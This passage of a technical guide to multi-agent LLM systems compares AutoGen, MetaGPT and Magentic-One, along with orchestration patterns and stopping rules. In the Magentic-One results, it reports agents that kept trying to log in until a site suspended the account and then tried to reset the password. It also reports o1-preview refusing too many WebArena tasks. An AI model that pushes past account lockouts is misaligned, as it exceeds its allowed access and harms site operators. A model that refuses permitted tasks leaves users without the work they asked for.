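3. The user proxy finds the code and runs it. Python stops with an error, because its `math` module has no `simplify` function. The user proxy returns the error message.
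4. The assistant calls the model again, now with the problem, the first program and the error in its history. The model writes a new program that uses `sympy`, a library for symbolic mathematics, and prints the result.
5. The user proxy runs the new program and reports that it succeeded, with the output `5*sqrt(42)/27`.
6. The assistant replies with the word TERMINATE. The user proxy recognizes this as the signal to stop and doesn't answer.

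The run takes six messages but only three model calls, because the user proxy makes none. The repair depends on the error message, which names the faulty function. AutoGPT also switched to `sympy` after this error, but its second program ran without an error and didn't print the result. AutoGPT had not fixed this two turns later, when the researchers stopped it.

### AutoGen's results

AutoGen's assistant and user proxy, running on GPT-4, solved 69.48% of the 5,000 competition mathematics problems in the MATH test set, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. GPT-4 alone could not run code, so the 14-point difference reflects the value of an interpreter and a chance to correct mistakes, and is not evidence for using several agents.

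Wu and colleagues also tested other systems on 120 problems of the highest difficulty, 20 from each of six subjects. One was a debate running on GPT-4, which used a modified version of Liang and colleagues' design of opposed debaters and a judge. It scored below plain GPT-4. Neither system had tools, so this comparison is fairer than the one with AutoGen, and it agrees with the design's poor results on ordinary questions in Chen and colleagues' tests. A single LangChain agent that could run Python also scored below plain GPT-4, so having an interpreter was not enough to improve the score.

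Strict scoring may explain part of the gap. In the one debate that Wu and colleagues published, on the same algebra problem, the final answer was 7√1050/189. They count it as wrong, but √1050 is 5√42, so the expression equals the correct answer, 5√42/27. The debaters had not simplified it completely, as the problem required. The debate was still flawed, because the negative side said it disagreed and then derived the same expression, and the judge declared it the winner for finding a mistake.

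**Retrieval.** In another application, the user proxy searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant passages to the assistant. If they don't contain the answer, the assistant replies "UPDATE CONTEXT", and the user proxy fetches the next best passages. Wu and colleagues tested this with 6,775 questions and 5,332 documents from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. About 19.4% of the questions triggered another search, and results were better than when the assistant could only reply that it didn't know. Here too, a single model call that could request another search would serve the same purpose.

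ALFWorld is a text simulation in which an agent has to complete household tasks, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. An assistant proposed actions and an executor carried them out. This pair completed 54% of 134 tasks, the same as ReAct, an established method in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting. Adding a third agent, the "grounding agent," raised the score to 69%. It supplied basic facts, such as the need to take an object before examining it, at the start and whenever the assistant proposed the same action three times in a row.

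Wu and colleagues wrote these facts after studying failed attempts. If those failures came from the 134 test tasks, the 69% is too optimistic for new tasks. A developer could reuse the trigger in another domain but would have to write new facts, because these are specific to ALFWorld's rules. They didn't compare the three agents with a single agent that had the same facts in its prompt, so the gain may come from the facts alone.

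The best evidence that a second agent helps comes from OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if one supplier stopped shipping to one coffee roastery. A writer agent produces the code, and a safeguard agent checks that it is safe before a third agent, the commander, runs it. Wu and colleagues compared this design with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate safeguard raised the F1 score for detecting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5. F1 combines the share of unsafe programs detected with the share of alarms that were justified. An agent seems to judge code better when it hasn't written it.

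These comparisons used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and older models. Plain GPT-4 in 2023 answered without tools, whereas current agents usually run code and read the results, so AutoGen's 14-point gain on MATH doesn't predict any gain over a current single agent. Similarly, GPT-4's failure to benefit from debate doesn't establish that a newer model would fail too. The benefit of the safeguard might also disappear with a model that checks its own code well, and a developer would need to repeat the test to find out.

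### Prescribed documents

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaces free conversation with a simulated software company in which each role must produce documents in a fixed format. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. The architect turns that into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, and the project manager divides up the work. An engineer then writes the code, and a quality assurance engineer writes tests.

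MetaGPT compares free conversation to a game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on. It also warns about idle chatter, such as an architect asking a product manager about lunch. In MetaGPT, the agents publish their documents in a shared pool, and each role reads only the kinds it needs; the architect, for example, mainly reads the requirements. An agent starts work once all its required documents have arrived. In early versions, the agents overlooked errors when they only read the code, so the engineer also runs its code against tests and can retry up to three times.

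Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with ChatDev, a system whose agents develop software through dialogue, on seven tasks drawn at random from a set of 70.

| Measure | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running code | MetaGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well the program runs (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections needed | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |

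MetaGPT's programs ran better even when the engineer couldn't run the code, so the documents may explain that improvement. But most of the drop in manual corrections came from running it. The comparison covers only seven tasks, and the two systems differ in more than the form of their messages. Hong and colleagues also credit MetaGPT with using half as many tokens per line of code, a measure that favours long programs. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP, two larger sets of short programming tasks. Running the code contributed 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points, respectively.

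MetaGPT's fixed documents make it hard to move to another subject. When Wu and colleagues gave it the algebra problem, it produced product goals, including a high level of customer satisfaction, and an analysis of six imaginary competitors. They stopped the run before it did any algebra. CAMEL's templates work with any subject but guarantee little about the result. A developer who wants MetaGPT's reliability on another kind of task has to work out which documents that task needs.

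### Do role prompts add accuracy?

Hong and colleagues tested the value of roles by removing some of them, on two tasks.

| Roles | How well the program runs (1 to 4) | Manual corrections | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
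| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The improvement is large, but each added role also brings a model call and a document for the engineer to read. The test can't separate the effect of telling a model that it is an architect from the effect of having a design before writing code. A score of 1.0 means the engineer's programs didn't work at all, which is surprisingly bad. Perhaps the engineer was prompted to work from a design that nobody had supplied.

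Wu and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of wording in a pilot study. They asked a model to choose the next speaker in a group of four agents, phrasing the request either as a role-play or as a plain task. With GPT-4, the group completed 11 of 12 tasks with the role-play wording and 8 with the plain wording. With GPT-3.5, it completed 9 and 7. Differences of two or three tasks out of 12 easily arise by chance. The study also varied the prompt for choosing speakers rather than the agents' own roles, so it doesn't show whether those roles help.

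In the debate experiments, Choi and colleagues found that medical roles slightly raised scores on medical questions, while Ferreira and colleagues found that unusual personas lowered accuracy. A role that fits the task may help a little and an irrelevant one may do harm, but no result here is strong enough to justify expecting a gain from the role alone.

A role is more useful when it gives an agent something the others lack, such as a tool, a separate history or the power to reject a result. In the chess program, for example, illegal moves disrupted the game when Wu and colleagues removed the board agent and told the players to make sure that all moves were legal. A developer can test whether a role prompt needs the sentence about who the agent is by deleting it, keeping the instructions, tools and output format, and checking whether the score changes.

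### What became of AutoGen

AutoGen began inside FLAML, an open-source library for automated machine learning, and moved to its own repository in October 2023. The developers started redesigning it in early 2024, after users asked for agents that were easier to reuse, debug and run at scale. Gagan Bansal, one of Wu's co-authors, presented the result, version 0.4, in early 2025. It uses the actor model, an established design for programs that do many things at once. Agents react to messages as a separate runtime delivers them, so the agents can run in different processes and even in different programming languages. A simpler layer on top still provides the assistant, the user proxy and the group chat.

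The project split during the redesign. According to the developer Saplin's article *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts*, some of the original creators parted ways with Microsoft in September 2024 and founded AG2 in November. They kept control of the Python packages `autogen` and `pyautogen`, so a developer who followed an old installation guide after the split could install AG2's software instead of Microsoft's. A Microsoft engineer commented on the article that parts of it were inaccurate and that a growing team at Microsoft was still investing in AutoGen.

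That investment lasted about another year. On October 1, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other library for building agents. The next day, according to the software company Atlan, it put AutoGen into maintenance mode, in which AutoGen would receive critical bug fixes and security patches but no new features. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on April 3, 2026, promised long-term support for it, and urges AutoGen users to migrate.

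In the new framework, the assistant from AutoGen's 2023 design keeps calling tools by itself until it has a result, so running code no longer requires a user proxy. For systems with several agents, Microsoft replaced the event-driven conversation with an explicit workflow graph, which developers can also write in YAML. Role prompts and tools should therefore be fairly easy to carry over, but the order in which agents act needs more work.

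AG2 describes itself as the continuation of the original project under its original creators. It plans for a new framework, first released as a beta, to become its official version at 1.0.

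## Choosing who acts next

Once a system has more than two agents, its developer must decide the order in which they act. This problem arises in *Automated Social Science* (2024), which simulates conversations between people. Two speakers can only alternate, but three can speak in 6 different orders and four in 24. Microsoft's Agent Framework offers five ready-made patterns: sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat and Magentic. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), all five have been stable in Python and .NET since July 8, 2026. They differ mainly in who picks the next agent and what each agent reads.

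An invented refund request illustrates the differences. A customer writes that her bank statement shows two $80 payments for order 1234, but she made only one and wants the other refunded. A billing agent can look up payments, a fraud agent can look up logins and delivery addresses, and a refund agent can pay money back. The second payment came from a device new to the account. She may have paid again from a new phone, or someone else may be using her account, so the company wants a fraud check before any refund. In all five patterns, the developer can also have the program pause until a person approves the refund.

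### Sequential

In a sequential system, the developer fixes the order in advance, such as the billing agent first, then the fraud agent, then the refund agent. If each turn is one model call, the request takes three. An agent that uses a tool needs at least one more call, whatever the pattern. By default, each agent reads the whole conversation so far.

This works well when the steps are known and each builds on the last, as in document review. But the program runs every step even if the billing agent finds only one payment, and it can't return to an earlier step, so the fraud agent can't query the billing agent about last month's payments.

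The default output can also surprise a developer, because it contains only the last agent's reply. In an example from Microsoft, a writer produces a tagline for an electric bicycle and a reviewer comments on it, but only the comment is printed. If the fraud check came last in the refund system, the customer would receive the fraud agent's assessment of her.

### Concurrent

In a concurrent system, several agents work on the same input at once, and none receives the others' replies. Microsoft illustrates this with the three translation agents from its sequential example. Each agent names the language of its input and translates the text into French, Spanish or English. Given "Hello, world!", all three report English when they work concurrently, whereas the Spanish agent reports French when they work in sequence.

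The billing and fraud agents can both start from the customer's message, so the customer waits only for the slower one. The refund agent has to wait until the fraud check is finished. By default the program returns a list of the replies. A developer can add a model call that combines them, which brings the total to four calls.

The pattern suits questions that benefit from separate opinions, and it tends to fail when the program combines them. The billing agent might recommend an immediate refund while the fraud agent recommends freezing the account, and neither can respond to the other. Microsoft's sample code for combining replies takes only each agent's last message and requests a summary of under 200 words. If the code can't read a reply, it inserts a short error note and continues. A refund system should stop instead, because a summary without the fraud agent's findings could still look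 complete.

### Handoff

In a handoff system, the current agent chooses which agent acts next. In Microsoft's (2026) billing example, a customer's message goes to a triage agent, which has one handoff tool for each agent it may pass the conversation to. The triage agent hands over to the billing agent, which hands over to the fraud agent, which hands over to the refunds agent. This takes four calls, one per agent, and needs no orchestrator.

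Unless the developer restricts them, any agent can hand over to any other. In an example from Microsoft, only the agent for returned goods can pass a customer to the refund agent. The company in the refund case would allow only the fraud agent to make that handover.

Handoff fits customer support, where the right specialist becomes clear only during the conversation. A typical fault is that an agent announces a handoff without making one. If the billing agent writes "I'll check this with our fraud team" but doesn't call the handoff tool, the program treats the message as a reply to the customer and waits for an answer. In an experimental autonomous mode, the program instead sends the agent a standard message telling it to continue. According to Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas*, agents can also pass a customer back and forth, although the framework checks for such loops.

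A router sends each request to one specialist, so for this request it would have to choose between billing and fraud. Microsoft (2026) notes this limit in a comparison of designs for a system with agents for orders, inventory and customer profiles. A primary agent that uses the specialists as tools can consult both, though they see only what it sends them. It also stays responsible for the answer, whereas in a handoff the receiving agent takes over the whole task.

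### Group chat

In a group chat, an orchestrator picks each speaker and sends every reply to all the agents. The billing agent could report the two payments, the fraud agent could ask whether both had the same delivery address, and the billing agent could answer. The sequential system doesn't allow this back-and-forth. Microsoft recommends group chat for work that goes through several rounds of review, and the sequential pattern for work with a strict order. The usual faults in a group chat are turns that add nothing and an agent that speaks too early. The orchestrator can select speakers in four ways.

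**A fixed order** needs no model call to choose the next agent and is easy to predict. The refund request takes three calls if each agent speaks once. But agents get a turn even when they have nothing to add, as when the copywriter used the last turn of the slogan example to say thank you.

**A programmed function** chooses the next agent based on what has happened so far. Microsoft's sample function keeps selecting a researcher until its message contains "I have finished", then selects a writer. If the researcher writes "my research is complete" instead, the function doesn't switch to the writer. A safer design has the fraud agent fill in a field with one of two values, which the function then reads.

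**Letting a model choose** who acts next is more flexible, but it adds a call before every turn and one more to end the chat, so the refund request takes seven calls. Wu and colleagues report that in the 2023 pilot study of AutoGen, described in the previous section, the role-play wording of the selection prompt also led to fewer model calls than the plain wording.

A model can choose the next agent more reliably when the conversation indicates who should respond. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) tested several GPT models on predicting the next speaker in group conversations. The models did well when the last speaker had addressed someone and poorly when anyone could have spoken, though in that case there may be no single right answer. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) uses such clues in a murder mystery game. A model call detects remarks that demand a response, such as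 a question to one player, and that player speaks next. Developers can get some of the same benefit by telling each agent to end its message with the name of the agent it needs.

**A list of allowed transitions** limits the model's choice. *Internet of Agents* (2024) divides a group chat into states, such as discussion or waiting for a task to finish, and defines which state can follow which. A model then picks the next state *s* and the next speaker *c* from the messages *M* and the current state:

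(*s*ₜ₊₁, *c*ₜ₊₁) = *f*(*M*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

For the refund, the list could allow the refund agent to speak only after the fraud agent. That ensures a fraud check takes place, but the refund agent could still speak after a bad result, so the program also has to check what the fraud agent found.

### The manager loop of Magentic-One

The Magentic pattern is a group chat whose orchestrator also plans the work. It comes from *Magentic-One*, a system that Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built at Microsoft Research for tasks on the web and with files. The manager, called the Orchestrator, keeps the facts and the plan in a task ledger and its assessment of the latest round in a progress ledger. In the refund case, the loop would run as follows.

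1. **Collect the facts.** The manager lists what it knows, what the agents need to look up, what they need to work out, and its own guesses. It might guess that the customer paid twice by mistake.
2. **Plan.** It reads a description of each agent and writes a plan in ordinary language: look up the payments, check the device, then decide on the refund. The plan serves as a hint, and neither the manager nor the agents have to follow it exactly.
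3. **Check progress.** It answers five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next? What should that agent be told or asked?
4. **Assign.** It sends the instruction to the chosen agent, for example "Check whether the account had used this device before." After the reply, it returns to step 3.
5. **Revise.** If the fraud agent keeps failing to open the login records, the manager counts the stalled rounds. Above a set limit, it writes down what went wrong and what the team has learned, updates the facts and guesses, and makes a new plan. All the agents then clear their histories and start again from the new ledger.
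6. **Answer.** Once the request is satisfied or the run reaches a limit, the manager reviews the transcript and gives a final answer or its best guess.

A best guess is reasonable in a benchmark that gives no credit for a blank answer, but in a refund system it could send money to a thief. A developer who reuses the loop there should make it refer the case to a person instead of guessing.

Without any revision, the refund takes ten calls: one for the facts, one for the plan, four progress checks, three agent turns and the final answer.

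| Pattern | Who picks the next agent | Agent turns | Other model calls | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | The developer, in advance | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Concurrent, then refund | The developer, in advance | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Handoff | The current agent | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Group chat, fixed order | The developer, in advance | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group chat, model's choice | The orchestrator | 3 | 4 | 7 |
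| Magentic | The manager | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The company already knows the order it wants, so the manager's planning adds little here. Microsoft suggests Magentic for tasks that a developer wouldn't trust to a fixed pipeline.

The manager depends on how the developer describes the agents. *AgentX* (2025) ran Magentic-One with one agent for each tool server, and the manager's only information about the agents was their descriptions. The manager needed extra descriptions of the servers to use some tools in its plans, but the two other designs tested did not.

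*Magentic-UI* (2025) adds a person who helps make the plan and approves every new version of it. Agent Framework offers a similar review. According to Microsoft, this review is on by default in .NET and off by default in Python, so a developer who moves a system between the two should set it explicitly.

### Magentic-One's results

Fourney and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena between August and October 2024. GAIA questions require several steps and tools. One example is which two US birthplaces of presidents are farthest apart from west to east. AssistantBench tasks involve finding information on real websites, while WebArena tasks use copies of typical sites, such as a shop and a forum. The table gives scores in percent, alongside the best entries on the public leaderboards as of October 21, 2024.

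| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Best other system | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA (300 questions) | 32.3 | 38.0 | 40.5 | 92.0 |
| AssistantBench (181 questions, partial credit) | 25.3 | 27.7 | 26.4 | |
| WebArena (812 tasks) | 32.8 | | 57.1 | 78.2 |

In the second version, o1-preview did the planning and wrote the code. This version has no WebArena score because o1-preview refused too many of the tasks.

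Magentic-One was close to the best systems of its time on two tests and well behind on the third. On GAIA, the margin of error is about ±5.5 points, so the test can't distinguish it from most of its rivals. These scores come from 2024 models and are little evidence of what the same loop would achieve with current ones.

Fourney and colleagues suggest that the planning helps on harder tasks but hurts performance on easy ones. Their AssistantBench results fit this, but their GAIA results don't. With o1-preview, the system beat the best competitor on GAIA's easiest level (54.8% against 53.8%) and lost on the hardest (22.9% against 26.5%).

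They also compared the manager loop with ordinary speaker selection, using GPT-4o and the 165 GAIA questions with public answers. Performance fell by 31% when they replaced the manager with AutoGen's group chat, which only picks the next speaker. This must be a relative drop, because removing the file-reading agent lowered performance by 39%, which is more than the GPT-4o version's entire score on the hidden questions. The group chat lacked ledgers, a plan, a check for loops and instructions to the agents. Any of these omissions could explain the difference, and a group chat whose manager also wrote instructions might have recovered much of the loss.

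The agents still got stuck in loops despite the check for them. GPT-4o sorted the logs by type of error, and the most common was repeating an unproductive action, such as the same failed search, followed by accepting a result without enough checking. In one case, the agents kept trying to log in to a test site until it suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. Fourney and colleagues estimate that a typical task takes dozens of model calls and tens of minutes, and costs perhaps several dollars.

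The team of agents carried over between the three tests with few changes. Fourney and colleagues kept the same agents and loop, but wrote a separate final prompt for each test's answer format and added login instructions and notes about the sites for WebArena. However, all three tests rely heavily on the web. On WebArena, the system solved 35.1% of the tasks used for debugging and 30.5% of the others. The researchers see this as mild overfitting, though a gap of that size could also be due to chance.

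A billing and fraud team is further from the original Magentic-One design, which divides workers by tool (a browser, a file reader, a code writer and a terminal) on the theory that a browser agent is useful for almost any task. Fourney and colleagues leave a comparison with teams divided by job to future work. In Agent Framework, the manager uses Magentic-One's 2024 prompts unless the developer replaces them, and Microsoft warns in its documentation that the pattern is untested outside the original design.

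### Passing on the transcript or a summary

Group chat and handoff send every message to every agent, and the sequential pattern does much the same. If the request has *q* tokens, each reply has *a* tokens and there are *n* turns, the agents read a total of

*nq* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. The sequential pattern has a setting that passes on only the previous agent's reply. A third option is a separate model call after each turn that updates a running summary, which the next agent reads together with the request. The table assumes 200 tokens for the request and 300 for each reply and each summary, and leaves out role prompts.

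| Turns | Input, full transcript | Input, last reply only | Input, running summary | Extra output for the summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,500 | 800 | 2,100 | 600 |
| 10 | 15,500 | 2,900 | 9,800 | 2,700 |
| 20 | 61,000 | 5,900 | 20,800 | 5,700 |

If output costs five times as much as input, the running summary is cheaper than the transcript only from the sixteenth turn on. For the three turns of the refund request, the summary would cost more than three times as much as the transcript. A summary is much cheaper if the working agent writes it as its normal reply. *AgentX* describes this in Magentic-One, where agents share only their reflections on the tool results.

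A summary gives the next agent less to read, but it can omit details that seemed unimportant to whoever wrote it. Suppose the billing agent's lookup returns two payments with their times, amounts and devices. If the billing agent writes only that the customer paid twice for order 1234, the fraud agent won't receive the one fact that should have raised suspicion, which is that a new device was used. If only the last reply is passed on, the refund agent will see the fraud agent's verdict but not the customer's message, and might not be able to tell which payment she disputes.

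Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* advises developers to rely on the shared history instead of summaries they write themselves. But even the full history in a handoff includes only the messages of the user and the other agents, while tool results stay with the agent that requested them. The fraud agent would therefore miss the new device here too, unless the billing agent mentions it. Developers can prevent this by writing a role prompt that requires the billing agent to report the time, amount, device and delivery address of each payment. These details are specific to the domain, so developers need to rewrite the list whenever they move the system to another one.

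A ledger outside the conversation avoids some of these losses. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, records each task's number, description, owner and status so that the orchestrator doesn't have to reconstruct them from a long transcript. In the refund example, such a ledger would show that the fraud agent had finished its check, but it would need another field for the result.

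### The same patterns in other frameworks

Most of these patterns are older than Agent Framework. Of its two predecessors, AutoGen had group chats in 2023, and Semantic Kernel offered sequential, parallel, group chat and handoff patterns in May 2025, according to Microsoft (2025).

*Internet of Agents* handles parallel work inside the group chat. One of its states pauses the conversation while an agent carries out a task, and another waits for tasks running in the background. With the second, the refund team could start the fraud check, keep discussing the payments and wait for the result before deciding. In Agent Framework, a developer would build this by combining patterns, since each produces an ordinary workflow graph that can be part of a larger one. Microsoft released version 1.0 of the YAML format for these graphs on July 23, 2026.

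## Setting stopping rules

Each of the patterns in the previous section needs a rule that ends the run and determines what the user receives. In the slogan example, the system counted turns, so it ran a fifth turn after the reviewer had already approved. That mistake did little harm, but a rule that ended the refund case before the fraud agent had replied could send money to a thief. Rules differ in what triggers them, and each kind can end a run too early or too late.

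| What the rule observes | It stops too early if... | It stops too late if... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A phrase in a message | an agent writes the phrase before the work is done | no agent writes it, or one words it differently |
| A count of rounds, messages, tokens or seconds | a hard task needs more than the limit | an easy task was finished long before |
| Agreement between agents | the agents share a mistake or give way to one another | one agent holds out over a detail |
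| Stability of answers across rounds | the agents are stuck on a wrong answer | answers keep changing without improving |
| A judge's decision | the judge makes the same mistake as the agents | the judge keeps requesting changes to a good answer |
| An external check, such as tests | the tests miss the error | a faulty test rejects every answer |

### Phrases, counts and tests

In AutoGen's default role prompt, Wu and colleagues instruct the assistant to reply TERMINATE when all tasks are complete. In CAMEL, the AI user ends the conversation with a fixed marker. In both, a language model decides when the work is finished, and the program only checks for the text. AutoGen's later versions stop when a message mentions the phrase, so "I will write TERMINATE once the tests pass" could end a run before any test has started. A separate field with fixed values, like the APPROVE or REVISE field in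 the even-numbers example, avoids this problem.

Counts are more dependable, but a developer has to know what they include. According to Microsoft, AutoGen's message limit counts the task, so a limit of ten allows nine replies. In a group chat, the program checks the limits once after each agent's response, even if that response contained several internal messages. An agent that makes many tool calls in one turn can therefore exceed a token limit before the next check.

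An external check is usually the best evidence that a task is done, if it tests the right thing. AutoGPT's second program for the algebra problem ran without an error but printed no result. A rule that stopped at the first error-free run would have accepted it.

### Combining limits: the Magentic settings

AutoGen lets developers join stopping conditions with AND and OR. A safety limit should be joined with OR, because with "ten messages AND the phrase", an agent that never writes the phrase can keep the run going indefinitely. *GAM-Agent* (2025), a system for reasoning about images, joins three conditions with OR. It ends a debate if the agents' uncertainty falls below a threshold, if that uncertainty barely changes between rounds, or if the debate reaches its maximum length.

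The Magentic pattern, in which a manager plans the work, has separate limits on rounds, stalls and resets. Microsoft sets these to 10, 3 and 2 respectively in an example where a researcher and a coder compare the energy use of three AI models.

| Limit | What it counts | What happens when the run reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 rounds | Agent turns over the whole run | The run ends |
| 3 stalls | Rounds in which the manager sees no progress | The manager makes a new plan and the agents start again with empty histories |
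| 2 resets | New plans of this kind | The run ends when the team would need a third |

A team that never makes progress stalls for three rounds, gets a new plan, stalls for three more, gets another plan and stalls again. The run ends after nine rounds because a third reset isn't allowed. If the team makes progress for two rounds before getting stuck, it reaches the ten-round limit before finishing its third plan. Raising the reset limit without raising the round limit therefore makes little difference. If each agent turn takes one model call, ten rounds with two resets take about 27 calls, including the manager's plans and progress checks.

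When the team reaches the stall limit, the user gets no answer and has to wait longer. At the other two limits, the user gets the manager's best guess, which the program should label because it can look just like a finished answer. Developers can check what their version returns by setting the round limit to one and running a task that needs more rounds.

The manager also decides what counts as a stall. If it treats a slow but useful search as one, the reset discards the agents' histories. It can also count repetition as progress, and then only the round limit will end the run. Repetition was the most common error in Magentic-One's logs, so this second mistake is a real risk.

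### What unanimous agreement is worth

Agreement is the most common signal for ending a debate. Suppose three independent agents answer a question with two options, and each is right with probability 0.6. They are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and all wrong with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. They are therefore unanimous 28% of the time, and

0.064 / 0.28 ≈ 23%

of their unanimous answers are wrong.

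Unanimity is some evidence that an answer is right. When three agents all agree, their answer is right 77% of the time, while the majority in a two-to-one split is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single agent. Adding agents makes unanimity more reliable but rarer. With five agents, a unanimous answer is right 88% of the time, but the agents are unanimous only 9% of the time.

Shared errors make agreement more common and less reliable. Suppose all three agents reason identically on some questions, so they are right or wrong together, and reason independently on the rest. Each agent is still right 60% of the time.

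| Questions on which the agents reason identically | Unanimous answers | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | 23% |
| 20% | 42% | 31% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 40% |

A developer who saw only how often the agents agreed would think the last system was the best.

With more options, independent agents would rarely agree on a wrong answer. With ten options and mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, only 0.4% of the unanimous answers from these three agents would be wrong. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a far higher share in four-round debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B on exam questions with ten options. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested random links.

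The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 of 4,158 questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The share ranged from 12% in mathematics to 35% in law. On the other 2,195 questions the agents agreed before reading one another's answers, and only 117 (5.3%) ended in wrong agreement. Agreement from the start is much better evidence of a correct answer than agreement reached during a debate. Wang, Xie and colleagues blame social reinforcement, in which agents persuade one another of a wrong answer. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the questions on which agents disagree are also harder.

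Free-text answers also make agreement harder to detect, because a program has to recognize when two wordings mean the same thing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a model call to compare answers. The prompt tells the model to count abbreviations and spelling variants as agreement, but not a different date, a different number or a partial overlap. If the agents don't agree, a moderator reads all the rounds and picks the most likely answer.

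### When to accept a group answer

A system doesn't have to answer every question. Wang, Xie and colleagues built a rule that either accepts the group's answer or passes the question to a person. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the program averages them. The program then needs a set of practice questions with known answers to find its threshold:

1. For each practice question, it calculates the score *s* = 1 − *P*, where *P* is the average probability the agents gave to the correct answer.
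2. It sorts the scores and picks a high one as the cutoff *q*. With 100 practice questions and a permitted error rate of 5%, this is the 96th smallest score.
3. For a new question, it keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *q*.
4. If one option remains, the program accepts it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

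This method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the remaining options include the correct one at least 95% of the time on average, as long as new questions resemble the practice questions. It does not guarantee that 95% of the accepted answers are correct. The guarantee also holds only for a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a debate that stops as soon as one option remains.

The table compares stopping at unanimous agreement with stopping when one option remains. "Settled" is the share of questions that met each rule within the four rounds. Accuracy covers only questions settled before the last round. Each unsettled question counts as four rounds in the average number of rounds.

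| Subject | Unanimity: settled | Accuracy | Rounds | One option left: settled | Accuracy | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 97.8% | 94.9% | 1.5 | 98.2% | 94.6% | 1.3 |
| Physics | 95.1% | 90.9% | 1.7 | 87.2% | 95.7% | 1.8 |
| Engineering | 90.1% | 82.6% | 2.0 | 52.6% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| Health | 93.4% | 84.8% | 1.7 | 34.2% | 93.0% | 3.2 |
| Law | 87.7% | 67.9% | 2.1 | 6.2% | 90.0% | 3.9 |

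The 22-point advantage in law is the paper's largest, but it is based on about 30 questions, presumably among the easiest. Because the cutoffs differ, the rule saves most of the rounds in mathematics but almost none in law. After the last round, an option in mathematics needed an average probability of at least 26% to remain, while in law 0.3% was enough, so an average of seven of the ten options remained. A developer who reused the mathematics cutoff in law would lose the guarantee, because each subject's cutoff must be set with its own practice questions.

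In a separate check on the final round, the rule flagged 81.9% of the 586 wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the 3,434 correct ones. Accuracy was about 96% among the unanimous answers it didn't flag, compared with 85% among all unanimous answers, but people would have to review more than two correct answers for every wrong one caught. In law, the rule flagged nearly everything, right or wrong.

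A much simpler rule, which accepts an answer if its average probability is at least 95%, flagged 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the correct ones. This trade-off is about as good as the conformal method's, so the conformal method is worth the extra work mainly if the reviewer can use its shortlist of options.

### Ending debates adaptively

Adaptive rules try to end easy debates early while letting hard ones continue. They save many rounds compared with long debates, but there is little evidence that they beat a short fixed limit.

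Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, tested a stopping rule based on the stability of answers. Seven agents debated for up to ten rounds. After each round, the program estimated how the number of correct agents was distributed over the questions, and it stopped the debate once this distribution had changed by less than 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for two rounds in a row. The debates ended after two to eight rounds and were between 0 and 1.03 points less accurate than debates that ran all ten.

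As described, the stopping test needs an answer key, because it counts correct answers. It also gives one stopping point for a whole set of questions, so it can help a developer choose a fixed limit but can't end an individual debate. The answers could also be stable and wrong. On one benchmark, by the second round, usually either all seven agents were right or none were. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.1 to 0.6 points higher with the adaptive limit than with a fixed three rounds, which is within the margin of error, and the adaptive debates took four to eight rounds. The number of rounds also mattered less than whether the agents debated at all. On a benchmark of sports knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.0% with the full debate and 81.8% with a majority vote.

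Wang and colleagues, who also tested random links, compared a three-round limit with two adaptive rules based on the agents' answers. The fixed limit had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens, although the adaptive rules did better on some individual tasks. Accuracy was close to its peak from the second round to the fifth.

Extra rounds can also do harm. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) used debates to decide whether documents were relevant to a search. When debates continued after the agents had agreed in the first round, 96% of the agreements survived the second. But in cases still unclear after two rounds, further debate pushed agents towards wrongly calling relevant documents irrelevant. Long debates also remove disagreements that would show which questions may need review. The study stopped debates after two rounds partly to preserve these disagreements.

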